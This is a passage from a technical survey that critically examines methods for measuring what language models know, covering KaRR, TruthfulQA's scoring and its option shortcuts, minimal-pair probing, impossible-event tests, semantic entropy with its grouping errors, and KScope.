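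The comparison with K-Prompts is the most useful because KaRR and K-Prompts use the same wordings. It suggests that multiple aliases and templates account for much of KaRR's advantage over LAMA@1, while weighting the prompts and dividing by chance together raise τ from 0.32 to 0.43.

The figures for detecting unknown facts are less impressive than they look, because they give only the share of facts with a human score below 0.5 that the method also classes as unknown. A method that classed every fact as unknown would get 100%. KaRR classes about 88% of the main set of facts as unknown for GPT2-XL, so picking facts at random at that rate would detect about 88% of the unknown ones, compared with KaRR's 95%. The paper doesn't report how many of the facts KaRR classes as unknown were ones the raters thought the model knew.

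The reported p-values, 0.03 for KaRR and 0.02 for ParaRel, are also inconsistent with the correlations. On the same 410 facts, the higher correlation should have the lower p-value, and a τ of 0.43 should have one far below 0.001. The correlations may still be right, but these p-values can't come from a standard test on 410 facts.

### Paraphrased prompts and false facts

A good measure of knowledge shouldn't change much when the tester switches to an equivalent prompt. Dong and colleagues scored GPT2-XL on 4,100 facts with each of three paraphrased templates and calculated the standard deviation of the results. It was 0.82 for KaRR, 0.94 for ParaRel, 1.37 for LAMA@1 and 2.27 for LAMA@10. The paper gives K-Prompts a variance of 2.34 and a standard deviation of 5.47, but 5.47 is almost exactly the square of 2.34, so somebody probably swapped the two figures. If so, the standard deviation for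 K-Prompts was nearly three times that for KaRR.

The researchers then looked for spurious correlations, where a model appears to know a fact because the template favours a common answer. They gave GPT2-XL templates without subjects, collected its most probable answers, and replaced the correct objects with these to create false facts. Only 14 of the 41 relations had suitable answers. A method should class all these false facts as unknown. The paper reports the share of false facts that each method wrongly counted as known, and the difference between this and the share of true facts it counted as known. The table gives both shares, worked out from these figures.

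| Method | False facts counted as known | True facts counted as known |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA@1 | 3.81% | 3.81% |
| LAMA@10 | 64.29% | 16.98% |
| ParaRel | 2.66% | 3.17% |
| K-Prompts | 0.00% | 7.54% |
| KaRR | 1.94% | 16.88% |

LAMA@1 didn't separate true facts from false ones at all here, and LAMA@10 counted far more false facts than true ones as known. KaRR counted about one in six true facts and one in fifty false facts as known.

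These false facts are the easiest for KaRR to reject. The researchers chose objects that are probable for any subject, so P(o|r) is high, which almost guarantees a low KaRRₛ. A false answer that the model connects with one specific subject would be a harder test.

### Scale and instruction tuning

For some of the 20 models, the table gives the percentage of the 10,691 facts that count as known, first by KaRR and then by each ratio alone.

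| Model | Parameters | KaRR | Subject ratio (KaRRₛ) | Relation ratio (KaRRᵣ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 0.12 billion | 5.86 | 0.25 | 37.78 |
| GPT | 0.12 billion | 9.57 | 4.30 | 31.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 1.56 billion | 12.27 | 12.12 | 30.38 |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 7.97 | 10.44 | 23.73 |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 12.37 | 5.30 | 44.67 |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 13.86 | 6.02 | 45.36 |
| Alpaca | 13 billion | 8.24 | 3.77 | 31.5 |
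| WizardLM | 13 billion | 16.90 | 1.13 | 50.24 |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 19.50 | 8.34 | 49.83 |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 14.56 | 6.98 | 44.80 |
| OPT | 175 billion | 23.06 | 19.89 | 42.31 |

Within a model family, larger models score higher on KaRR. Dong and colleagues describe this as following a scaling law. T5's score rises from 3.22% at 0.74 billion parameters to 9.52% at 3 billion, while LLaMA's rises only 0.7 points between 13 billion and 65 billion. In the OPT family, the larger models did better both on the relations where the smallest model scored highest and on those where it scored lowest.

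Comparisons between model families are harder to believe. The original GPT, from 2018, scores higher than Falcon, which has nearly 60 times as many parameters, and GPT2-XL scores about the same as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The researchers suggest that training data explains some such differences. Another possible reason is that a threshold fitted to GPT2-XL doesn't suit models that spread their probability differently.

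The separate ratios show how much of the score comes from the relation. If the same threshold of 22 applies to each column, naming the subject raised the answer's probability more than 22-fold for only 1.13% of facts in WizardLM, while KaRR counts 16.90% as known. Most of those known facts therefore had a subject ratio of 22 or lower, and a higher relation ratio raised their score above the threshold. The subject may still have mattered, since a ratio of 10 is well above chance, but part of the score reflects the model's knowledge of what type of answer the relation calls for.

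Alpaca, WizardLM and Vicuna are LLaMA models trained further on instructions or conversations. Alpaca scores 5.6 points below the LLaMA model of the same size, while Vicuna scores 5.6 points above it. Dong and colleagues infer that instruction tuning can make a model less reliable about facts, and that training on data from a more knowledgeable model can add knowledge.

The scores can't establish either claim. Further training can change how a model continues an unfinished sentence without changing the facts it has stored, and KaRR measures only the continuation. In the paper's examples, LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna all named Shakespeare's profession correctly when the prompt used his real name. When the prompt used "Swan of Avon" instead, LLaMA described a cargo ship, Alpaca a boatman and Vicuna a paddle steamer.

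### What a ratio to chance leaves out

A ratio can be high even when both of its probabilities are tiny. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001, and both averages in the denominators are 0.00002. KaRR is then 50, so the fact counts as known, although the model would produce the answer about once in 1,000 attempts. The Shakespeare fact, by contrast, counts as unknown with a probability of 0.28 and a KaRR of 20. The model in the first example has learned something, since the subject and the relation both make the answer much more probable, but it is hardly reliable.

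KaRR's formula omits the constant α that contrastive assessment used to dampen such ratios. Subtracting the probabilities instead of dividing them can reverse the order of two facts. Compared with P(o|s), the Shakespeare fact has a difference of 0.273 and a ratio of 40, while the improbable answer has a difference of about 0.001 and a ratio of 50. Dong and colleagues discuss subtraction and argue that it would only require a different threshold, but changing the threshold cannot reverse the order of two facts.

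Common answers have the reverse problem, as they do with PMI. If a model gives "French" an average probability of 30% in prompts that ask for somebody's native language, KaRRₛ can't exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, even when the model is certain about a particular person. For KaRR to pass the threshold of 22, KaRRᵣ would have to be above 145, so "French" would need an average probability below 0.7% in prompts about the same person's other properties.

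KaRR also never compares the right answer with a wrong one. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.3 and Sydney 0.6, so it would answer Sydney twice as often. If Canberra's average probability is 0.003 in both denominators and Sydney's is 0.01, Canberra scores 100 and Sydney scores 60. Both scores pass, so KaRR counts the model as knowing two incompatible answers.

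*Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) also uses false answers to define knowledge. Under its definition, a model knows a fact if it gives the true statement a higher probability than versions with a wrong object of the same type. The paper samples up to 50 such objects for each relation. If Sydney is in the sample, the model in the example doesn't know the capital of Australia by this definition.

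## TruthfulQA and other tests with tempting false answers

If a tester samples 50 wrong capitals for Australia at random, most will be easy to reject, and the sample may leave out Sydney. TruthfulQA uses false answers that many people believe, so they probably appear often in a model's training data.

### Questions that invite a misconception

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories such as health, law, proverbs and conspiracies. The questions were written to provoke "imitative falsehoods", false statements that are highly probable in the kind of text a model learned from. For example, GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack. Better training should reduce a model's arithmetic mistakes, but a model that imitates human writing more accurately may repeat popular misconceptions more often.

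The researchers started with questions that some people would get wrong. They sampled several answers to each from the largest GPT-3 model and threw out the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380, which they did not test on the model.

Each question has a set of true reference answers and a set of false ones. Lin and colleagues took the true answers from Wikipedia or another source and added common variations. For the false ones, they also searched the web for misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories about the subject.

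In the main test, the model writes its own answer and a person judges it. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful. GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions when the prompt told it to avoid myths and to decline unless it was certain, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. With a prompt that imitated a conspiracy theorist, it was truthful on 12.5%. The model had the same stored facts in both cases, so a false answer doesn't show that it lacked the true one. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of the questions, and both truthful and informative on 87%.

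### The MC2 score

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, in which the tester computes the probability of every reference answer separately. If T is the set of true answers to a question q and F the set of false ones, the score is

MC2 = P(T|q) / [P(T|q) + P(F|q)]

MC2 is the log-ratio score in another form. If score = log P(T|q) − log P(F|q), then MC2 = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A log-ratio of zero gives an MC2 of 50%, and a true set four times as probable as the false set gives 80%.

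Here is an example with invented probabilities for the question "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?"

| Reference answer | Set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing in particular happens" | True | 0.002 |
| "Nothing much happens" | True | 0.001 |
| "You will develop arthritis" | False | 0.005 |
| "You may develop arthritis" | False | 0.004 |

The probabilities of the true answers add up to 0.003 and those of all four answers add up to 0.012, so MC2 is 25%. If the tester deletes "You may develop arthritis", MC2 rises to 0.003 / 0.008, or 37.5%, although the model hasn't changed. The score for guessing also depends on how many true and false answers are listed. A model that gave every answer the same probability would score 50% with all four answers and 67% after the deletion.

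Another score, MC1, keeps only one true answer and counts the model as correct if it gives that answer a higher probability than each of the four or five false ones that a question usually has. Extra paraphrases of a misconception can lower this score too, because any one of them may be more probable than the true answer.

The sets are only rough equivalence classes, because the answers in each set differ in meaning. For "Where is Walt Disney's body?", the true set includes the statements that his body was cremated, that it was interred in Forest Lawn Memorial Park, and that it was interred in the U.S. A model could give the last one a high probability just from knowing that Disney was American. The false set includes theories that he is frozen and that he is buried under a Pirates of the Caribbean ride. Because MC2 compares a mixture of truths with a mixture of falsehoods, a high score doesn't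 show which truth the model knows.

The lists are also incomplete. When the researchers judged models' written answers, about 80% closely matched a reference answer in meaning. But MC2 counts only the exact strings on the list, and a model may give most of its probability to other strings.

### When larger models did worse

Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful. The smallest GPT-3 model tested, with 350 million parameters, was truthful on 37.0% of questions, and the largest on 20.4%. GPT-Neo/J, a similar family of open models, fell from 43.6% at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion. Larger models also did worse on the multiple-choice version, where no model did significantly better than guessing.

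Part of the smaller models' lead came from uninformative answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered, "You smash a mirror." The largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The order reverses if only answers that are both truthful and informative count. The share of such answers rises from 14.2% for the smallest GPT-3 to 18.2% for the largest, and from 10.3% for the smallest GPT-Neo/J to 18.2% for the largest. Uninformative answers are less likely to explain the multiple-choice results, since the model doesn't write anything there.

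The filtering also put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because the researchers had removed questions that it got right. It still scored lower than the smallest version on the unfiltered questions, with an average truth score (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.284 compared with 0.378. This gap of 0.094 is smaller than the gap of 0.121 on all 817 questions. GPT-Neo/J showed a similar decline with size, although the researchers had not filtered the questions against it.

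Lin and colleagues tested whether larger models did worse because of the questions' style or syntax. They changed one to three words in each question so that it no longer invited a misconception. For example, GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies originated in China, but it correctly said that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. In every model family, larger models did better than smaller ones on the changed questions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. Both results suggest that the misconceptions caused many of the errors.

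The decline with size didn't last. In results the researchers added later, the largest models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI improved with size, though slowly. By 2025, the most capable models often had the highest scores, and even base models seemed to improve with size. Base models still scored well below chat-tuned models that were about equally capable on other tests. Further training therefore seems to make models more inclined to give the true answer, so a TruthfulQA score reflects this inclination as well as knowledge.

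### Telling the options apart without the question

MC1 originally scored each answer separately, so the model never saw the alternatives. Later testers often listed all the options in the prompt and asked the model to pick one. The researcher Alex Turner pointed out that this allows a shortcut. Several false options may be paraphrases of one another, and a model can rule them out without reading the question. If three of the four false options repeat the same misconception, ruling them out leaves two options, and a guess between them is right half the time instead of a fifth.

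In 2025, TruthfulQA's creators released a version with one true and one false answer per question. They chose the false answer by hand to express the misconception, and kept it close to the true one in format and length where they could. Models performed similarly on the old and new versions. The strongest model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, probably performed close to human level. The others, including all the open models, had room to improve.

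The creators reasoned that if the extra options gave useful clues, capable models would do better with all the options than with just two. Nearly all models did better with two, so the creators concluded that past results were probably valid. They still recommended the new two-option version because future models might use those clues.

This is weak evidence, because guessing is right half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. It scores 80% with two options and 68% with five. If it can rule out two of the five as near-duplicates, it scores about 73%. A model could therefore use the shortcut and still do better on the two-option version.

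### The message and its form

The true and false answers in TruthfulQA often differ in wording as well as truth. For example, one true reference answer is a denial that "cough CPR" works, while the false answer is a simple statement that coughing helps. A difference in their probabilities could come from the wording or the content.

Linguists have the same problem when they test whether a model has learned grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat the probability of a sentence as the product of two hidden causes: the message m that somebody wants to express, and whether they express it grammatically, g. Summing over all possible messages and both values of g gives

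P(s) = sum over m and g of P(s|m, g) × P(g|m) × P(m)

A language model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", because "he" appears in text far more often than "Cordelia". This difference in frequency can outweigh a grammatical error, so a model that has learned the grammar might still give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself".

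To isolate the grammar, the tester uses a minimal pair, which is a grammatical sentence s and a version s′ with one error and, as nearly as possible, the same message. In Hu and colleagues' model of errors, a writer makes an error with a small probability ε, and there are K possible errors to make. For a minimal pair, this gives approximately

P(s) = P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(s′) = P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε / K

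When both sentences have the same message, the message cancels out and the ratio is K / ε. If ε is 0.01 and K is 100, the correct sentence is 10,000 times as probable as the faulty one. But if the sentences have different messages, the faulty one can be more probable when its message is more than 10,000 times as common.

Hu and colleagues tested this account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, as the account predicts for sentences that share a message. The correlation was generally weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning. In English, two models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs.

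The researchers then pooled the sentences and looked for a score that would separate the grammatical ones from the rest. No score had an AUC above 0.75, where AUC is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one. The researchers call this separation poor, but it is on the same scale as the 80% for pairs, so pairing may add as little as five points over the best pooled score. The best pooled scores were averages per token, one of them also corrected for how common each token is. Like matching sentences in pairs, these corrections apparently reduce the effect of sentence length and word frequency.

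Unlike a grammar test, which changes only the form of a message, a test of knowledge has to keep the form and change the message, for example by changing one word so that a true statement becomes false. The difference in probability then depends mainly on P(m), how often people express each message. People write many things because they are true, but they also write myths and leave obvious facts unsaid. The formula has no separate term for truth, so even a perfectly matched pair measures knowledge only to the extent that the true message is also more likely to appear in text.

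### Improbable and impossible events

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether models give a higher probability to a sentence about something possible but rarely written about than to a sentence about something impossible. The two sentences in each pair differ by one word, and the impossible sentence always puts a lifeless thing in a role that requires a living thing.

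The false sentence is most tempting when its last word fits the context. For example, "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" is impossible, but brakes are related to cars. Ending the sentence with "explorer" makes it possible, though odd, and explorers have nothing to do with parking. The researchers also used impossible last words that don't fit the context, such as "stamp".

The table shows how often models gave the possible sentence the higher probability. The example words complete "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ...". Each comparison used 154 English pairs. The results cover 40 base models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

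| Possible word | Impossible word | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" (typical) | "stamp" (doesn't fit) | 95.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| "doctor" (typical) | "medication" (fits) | 85.8% | 93.0% | 98.1% |
| "patient" (unusual, fits) | "stamp" (doesn't fit) | 87.1% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| "patient" (unusual, fits) | "medication" (fits) | 69.0% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| "guest" (unusual, doesn't fit) | "stamp" (doesn't fit) | 68.4% | 77.7% | 84.5% |
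| "guest" (unusual, doesn't fit) | "medication" (fits) | 16.8% | 32.4% | 42.6% |

In the hardest comparison, every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Scores on the Mandarin version, which used 57 pairs and fewer models, ranged from 22% to 50%.

Larger models were no better at it. The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had the lowest English score, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM had the highest. Michaelov and colleagues also followed Pythia, a family of ten models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. At the end of training, the smallest model gave "doctor" a higher probability than "medication" in 60.6% of such pairs, and the largest did so in 92.3%. In the comparison between "guest" and "medication", the smallest scored 29.7% and the largest 29.0%.

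The researchers conclude that the apparent understanding of events in earlier studies may largely reflect how typical an event is and how well the words fit together. Their results support this, but the models seem to have learned something more. In the two fairest comparisons in the table, either both words fit the context or neither does, so fit can't explain a preference for the possible sentence. The models still preferred it about three quarters of the time in each.

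Word frequency may explain some of that preference. In a statistical analysis of the English pairs, models did better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common. Adding frequency improved the analysis more than adding fit or typicality did. Some impossible sentences might also make sense figuratively, although human raters found them much less plausible than the possible ones.

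### How to choose the false answers

When a false answer is too easy to rule out, a model can get the question right without the knowledge being tested. For example, a model could prefer "doctor" to "stamp" as the thing that can discover a cure just by associating doctors with disease, without knowing anything about who can discover things. Even Pythia with 70 million parameters got 92.3% of such pairs right, so a tester who used only these pairs would conclude that nearly every model knows stamps can't discover cures.

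With "guest" and "medication", the false answer is so strongly associated with the prompt that the test mostly measures whether the model can avoid following the association. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. PMI would correct for how common a word is but not for this association, because the word "disease" also makes "medication" more probable.

A better check is to keep the context and change the relation, as contrastive knowledge assessment does. Suppose a model gives "medication" 4 times the probability of "guest" after "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", but 40 times the probability after "The cure for the disease had nothing to do with the". The model still fails the original comparison, but the advantage of "medication" is ten times smaller with "was discovered by". This suggests that the model has learned something about what can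 make a discovery. The tester has to choose a second sentence that both words suit about equally well.

For an ordinary factual question, the false answer should be of the same type as the true one. A model that prefers Canberra to "kangaroo" as the capital of Australia may know only that a capital is a city. The two answers should also be about equally long and equally common as strings. Sydney matches Canberra in type and length but is much more famous, so the tester should correct for frequency or add a less famous city such as Hobart. If the tester paraphrases one answer, the other needs as many paraphrases, as the ParaEval results showed.

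The false answer should also be one the model might plausibly give. People's misconceptions are a reasonable source, but a model may make mistakes that people don't, and it may not repeat the popular ones. Testers can also sample wrong answers from the model itself. Filtering questions against a model, as Lin and colleagues did, finds its weak points but makes its score a poor estimate of how often it is wrong in general, and makes comparisons with other models unfair. A tester who wants to compare models should filter against one that isn't in the comparison, or report scores on the unfiltered questions separately.

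Finally, an answer labelled false must actually be false. This is harder to ensure with tempting answers, because many of them are nearly true or true in some sense. Lin and colleagues asked an outside checker to choose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions, and the checker disagreed with them on 7. They thought some of these were the checker's mistakes. After further checks, they reworded 43 questions and estimated that people would dispute their judgments on 2% to 6% of questions. Errors of this size hardly mattered when GPT-3 scored 58% and a person 94%, but they could change the ranking of two models that both score above 90%.

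## Semantic entropy and the grouping of sampled answers by meaning

KaRR, ParaEval and TruthfulQA score answers from a list fixed before the test, so they miss any wording that isn't on it. A tester can avoid needing a list by having the model answer the same question many times in its own words. The tester then groups the replies that mean the same thing and uses each group's share of the replies to estimate its probability. This works even when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities.

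In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) grouped sampled answers by meaning to measure how uncertain a model is about what to answer, rather than how to phrase it. They called this measure semantic entropy.

### How the method works

The tester samples several answers from the model, typically ten, then uses a second, smaller model to group them by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a language model further trained to label the relation between two sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" do. "Paris" alone isn't a statement, so the researchers put the question in front of each answer before comparing them.

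The algorithm goes through the answers in order. It compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, adds it to a group if they match, and otherwise starts a new group. The tester then computes the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −(sum of P(C|q) × log P(C|q) for every group C)

Semantic entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing. For ten answers, it reaches its maximum of log 10, or about 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings and 0.33 over the two meanings.

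Here is a longer example with invented numbers, for ten answers to "Where was Marie Curie born?"

| Group | Sampled answers | Share of samples | Summed string probability | Same, divided by the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | "Warsaw" (3 times), "She was born in Warsaw" (2), "Warsaw, Poland" (1) | 0.6 | 0.28 + 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Poland | "Poland" (2) | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Paris | "Paris" (1) | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
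| France | "France" (1) | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

"Poland" forms its own group because being born in Warsaw entails being born in Poland, but not the other way round. The semantic entropy, computed from each group's share of the samples, is 1.09. Treating the six different strings as six separate answers would have given 1.70.

The last two columns are for testers who can see the model's probabilities. They sum the probabilities of the distinct strings in each group. The four groups total 0.72, so the other 0.28 belongs to strings that weren't sampled. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, divide by the total so that the groups add up to 1, which gives an entropy of 0.84 here. For measuring knowledge, the undivided 0.52 is more useful, because it is a lower bound on P(A|q) for the class of answers that say Warsaw.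 Farquhar and colleagues average each string's log-probability over its tokens before adding, so their own totals are not probabilities and can't serve as this bound.

The 2023 paper instead estimated semantic entropy as a plain average of −log P(C|q) over the groups. This gives a rare group as much weight as a common one, although Kuhn and colleagues call the estimate unbiased. For the Paris example, it gives 1.20 instead of 0.33. The 2024 version avoids this problem by weighting each group by its probability.

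The shares estimate the model's own probabilities only if the tester samples from those probabilities unchanged. Most programs have a temperature setting, and values below 1 make likely tokens even more likely. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 but drew only from the most probable tokens at each step, so some rare answers could never appear. Both choices are reasonable for detecting errors, but they distort an estimate of P(A|q).

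### The first experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of base models, on TriviaQA and on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage. When the largest version, with 30 billion parameters, got a TriviaQA question right, its ten answers had 1.89 different meanings on average, compared with 3.89 when it got the question wrong.

The main measure was the AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Semantic entropy reached 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the groups did nearly as well on TriviaQA (0.79) but not on CoQA (0.66). The researchers counted an answer as right if it shared enough words with the reference answer. This is a fairly loose standard, but they report similar results with other standards.

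Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test with six chat-tuned models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. The models answered in full sentences, and GPT-3.5 judged entailment. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state gave 0.687. The version of semantic entropy that only counts samples did about as well as the one that uses probabilities.

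The researchers also applied the counting version to GPT-4, whose probabilities weren't available at the time. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, which the researchers broke into 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer and checked whether new answers agreed with it. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true.

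### Errors in the grouping

Sameness of meaning is transitive. If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. The algorithm relies on this when it compares a new answer with only one member of each group. But a model that judges entailment can make mistakes, so its judgements may not be transitive.

Suppose the judge matches "Warsaw" with "Warsaw, Poland" and also, wrongly, "Warsaw, Poland" with "Poland", but doesn't match "Warsaw" with "Poland". If the algorithm compares each answer with the first member of a group, as Farquhar and colleagues' does, the result depends on which answer happened to come first:

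| First answer | Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw, Poland" | 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 |
| "Warsaw" | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 1.09 |
| "Poland" | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 1.17 |

Recent papers group answers in different ways. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) compares each answer with the most probable member of a group, so the order of sampling doesn't matter, but the procedure still assumes transitivity. It also produces a finer and a coarser grouping, depending on how sure the judges have to be. *HEDGE* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, merges all answers connected by a chain of matches. This guarantees transitivity, but a single wrong match can join two large groups. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a claim joins a group if it matches any member, and a second algorithm then breaks up the larger groups.

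Better judgement of entailment wouldn't settle how fine the groups should be. If the question had been which country Marie Curie was born in, "Warsaw" and "Poland" would be the same answer, and so would "Paris" and "France". The ten answers would form two groups of eight and two, with an entropy of 0.50 instead of the original 1.09. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case in which a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. The algorithm put them in different groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, although the model had been right every time.

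Human judges might not settle such cases either. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) labels differences in specificity "neutral" and notes that people agree much less on neutral pairs than on entailment or contradiction.

For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, in which two answers match if at least one entails the other and they don't contradict each other. This would put "Warsaw" and "Poland" together. But the rule isn't transitive even with a perfect judge, because "Europe" would match both "Warsaw" and "Paris", which don't match each other.

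Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found DeBERTa's judgements 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% accurate on CoQA. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an audit that found about 94% accuracy for a large language model as judge, with most of the errors on long-winded refusals to answer. This accuracy is good for a single comparison, but grouping ten answers takes at least nine comparisons. If each had an independent 7.3% chance of error, about half of all questions would have at least one mistake. The errors probably cluster on difficult pairs, so fewer questions would be affected. The model looks less certain than it is when the judge wrongly splits a group, and more certain when it wrongly merges two.

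In *Functional Entropy* (2026), models wrote computer code, and an entailment judge put all the answers to a prompt into one group for over 80% of the Python and SQL prompts. Semantic entropy was therefore close to useless for detecting incorrect code. Grouping the programs by what they do instead gave much more varied groups and better detection.

With short answers, entailment may add more errors than it removes. In *Anchor and Check* (2026), switching from simple string matching to entailment lowered the AUC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points on TriviaQA and a set of search queries. The entailment judge was a small model, so a stronger one might have done better. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUC of 0.595 for detecting false answers, far below the 0.79 from 2024. The two tests differ in too many ways to say how much of the gap is due to the grouping.

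### What ten samples can miss

Even when every answer is in the right group, the estimated probabilities still have sampling error. If 6 of 10 sampled answers are in the Warsaw group, the 95% confidence interval for that group's true probability is about 26% to 88%.

For an answer that never appears, there is a simple rule. The chance of missing an answer with probability p in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest probability that is still consistent with never seeing the answer:

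p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

With ten samples the exact limit is 26%, so a model could give a right answer a quarter of the time without the tester seeing it. With 100 samples the limit is 3%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%. A tester who already knows the right answer can compute the probability of its wordings directly, and may find answers the model knows but sampling never produces. For rarer behaviour that nobody can list as strings, ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes ways to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. These methods either steer the sampling towards inputs that produce the behaviour or extrapolate from the model's internal activations. So far they have been applied only to single tokens in very small models.

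Missing groups also make the entropy too low. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrowed a correction from ecology, where researchers who have counted the animals in a sample want to know how many species they haven't seen. The correction uses the number of species, or here groups, that appear exactly once. If k groups turn up in n samples and f of them appear only once, the estimated total number of groups is

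k × n / (n − f)

The Marie Curie example has four groups, two of which appear once each, so the estimate is 4 × 10 / 8 = 5. This would be right if all groups were about equally common, which they rarely are. McCabe and colleagues use the larger of this estimate and a second one based on the judge's entailment probabilities.

They tested five models with up to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions, using the entropy from 100 samples as the true value. With ten samples, their corrected estimate was closer to this value than the usual estimate in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The improvement was largest on biomedical questions, where the mean squared error for Gemma 3 fell from 1.79 to 0.69. The estimated number of meanings was also better than semantic entropy at identifying wrong answers. A hundred samples still miss rare groups, so the true entropy is probably somewhat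 higher than the value they used.

McCabe and colleagues left the grouping unchanged, and they point out that wrong splits raise the entropy estimate while missing groups lower it. The two errors can partly cancel, so an estimate may look accurate even when both the groups and the sample are poor.

### Agreement and truth

Semantic entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right. If nine of a model's ten answers are that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and one is that it doesn't, the entropy is 0.33, and it would be the same with the proportions reversed. If the model gives the misconception every time, the entropy is zero.

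Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein mutation and sometimes a different one. Errors learned from training data are stable across samples, so the method misses them. The AUC of 0.79 therefore depends on how many of the errors in a test are confabulations. It would probably be lower on questions chosen for popular misconceptions, like TruthfulQA's.

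Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe a small Qwen model whose sampled answers to a maths question agreed on a wrong result. The semantic entropy was therefore low, but the model's internal state was close to a pattern associated with uncertainty. This is only one example, but it suggests that sampled answers can agree even when uncertainty is detectable inside the model.

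High semantic entropy can also mislead, because a question may have several correct answers. A model that names a different neighbour of Germany each time it is asked may know all nine. One of McCabe and colleagues' question sets includes questions with up to 722 acceptable answers, so varied answers to them don't show that the model lacks knowledge.

To measure knowledge, a tester therefore has to identify the correct group and look at its probability. The entropy adds only a partial description of how the answers are spread out. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that gives three answers with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 with one that gives them 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Both have an entropy of about 0.95 in natural logs, even though the first has two equally likely leading answers and the second clearly favours one.

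### Testing which answers stand out

KScope is a series of statistical tests that sort a model's answers to a question into five knowledge statuses. The answers that stand out, which Xiao and colleagues call the modes, determine the status:

| Status | Answers that stand out | Correct answer among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent correct | One | Yes |
| Conflicting correct | Several, but not all | Yes |
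| Absent | None, or mostly invalid replies | – |
| Conflicting wrong | Several, but not all | No |
| Consistent wrong | One | No |

The tester collects 100 answers, spread over 20 paraphrases of the question. If significantly more than half are refusals or fall outside the possible answers, the knowledge counts as absent. The tester then checks whether the valid answers differ from an even spread. If they don't, the model may be guessing, and the knowledge again counts as absent. When there are three possible answers, the tester also checks whether two of them stand out from the third, and then whether one of those two is significantly more frequent than the other.

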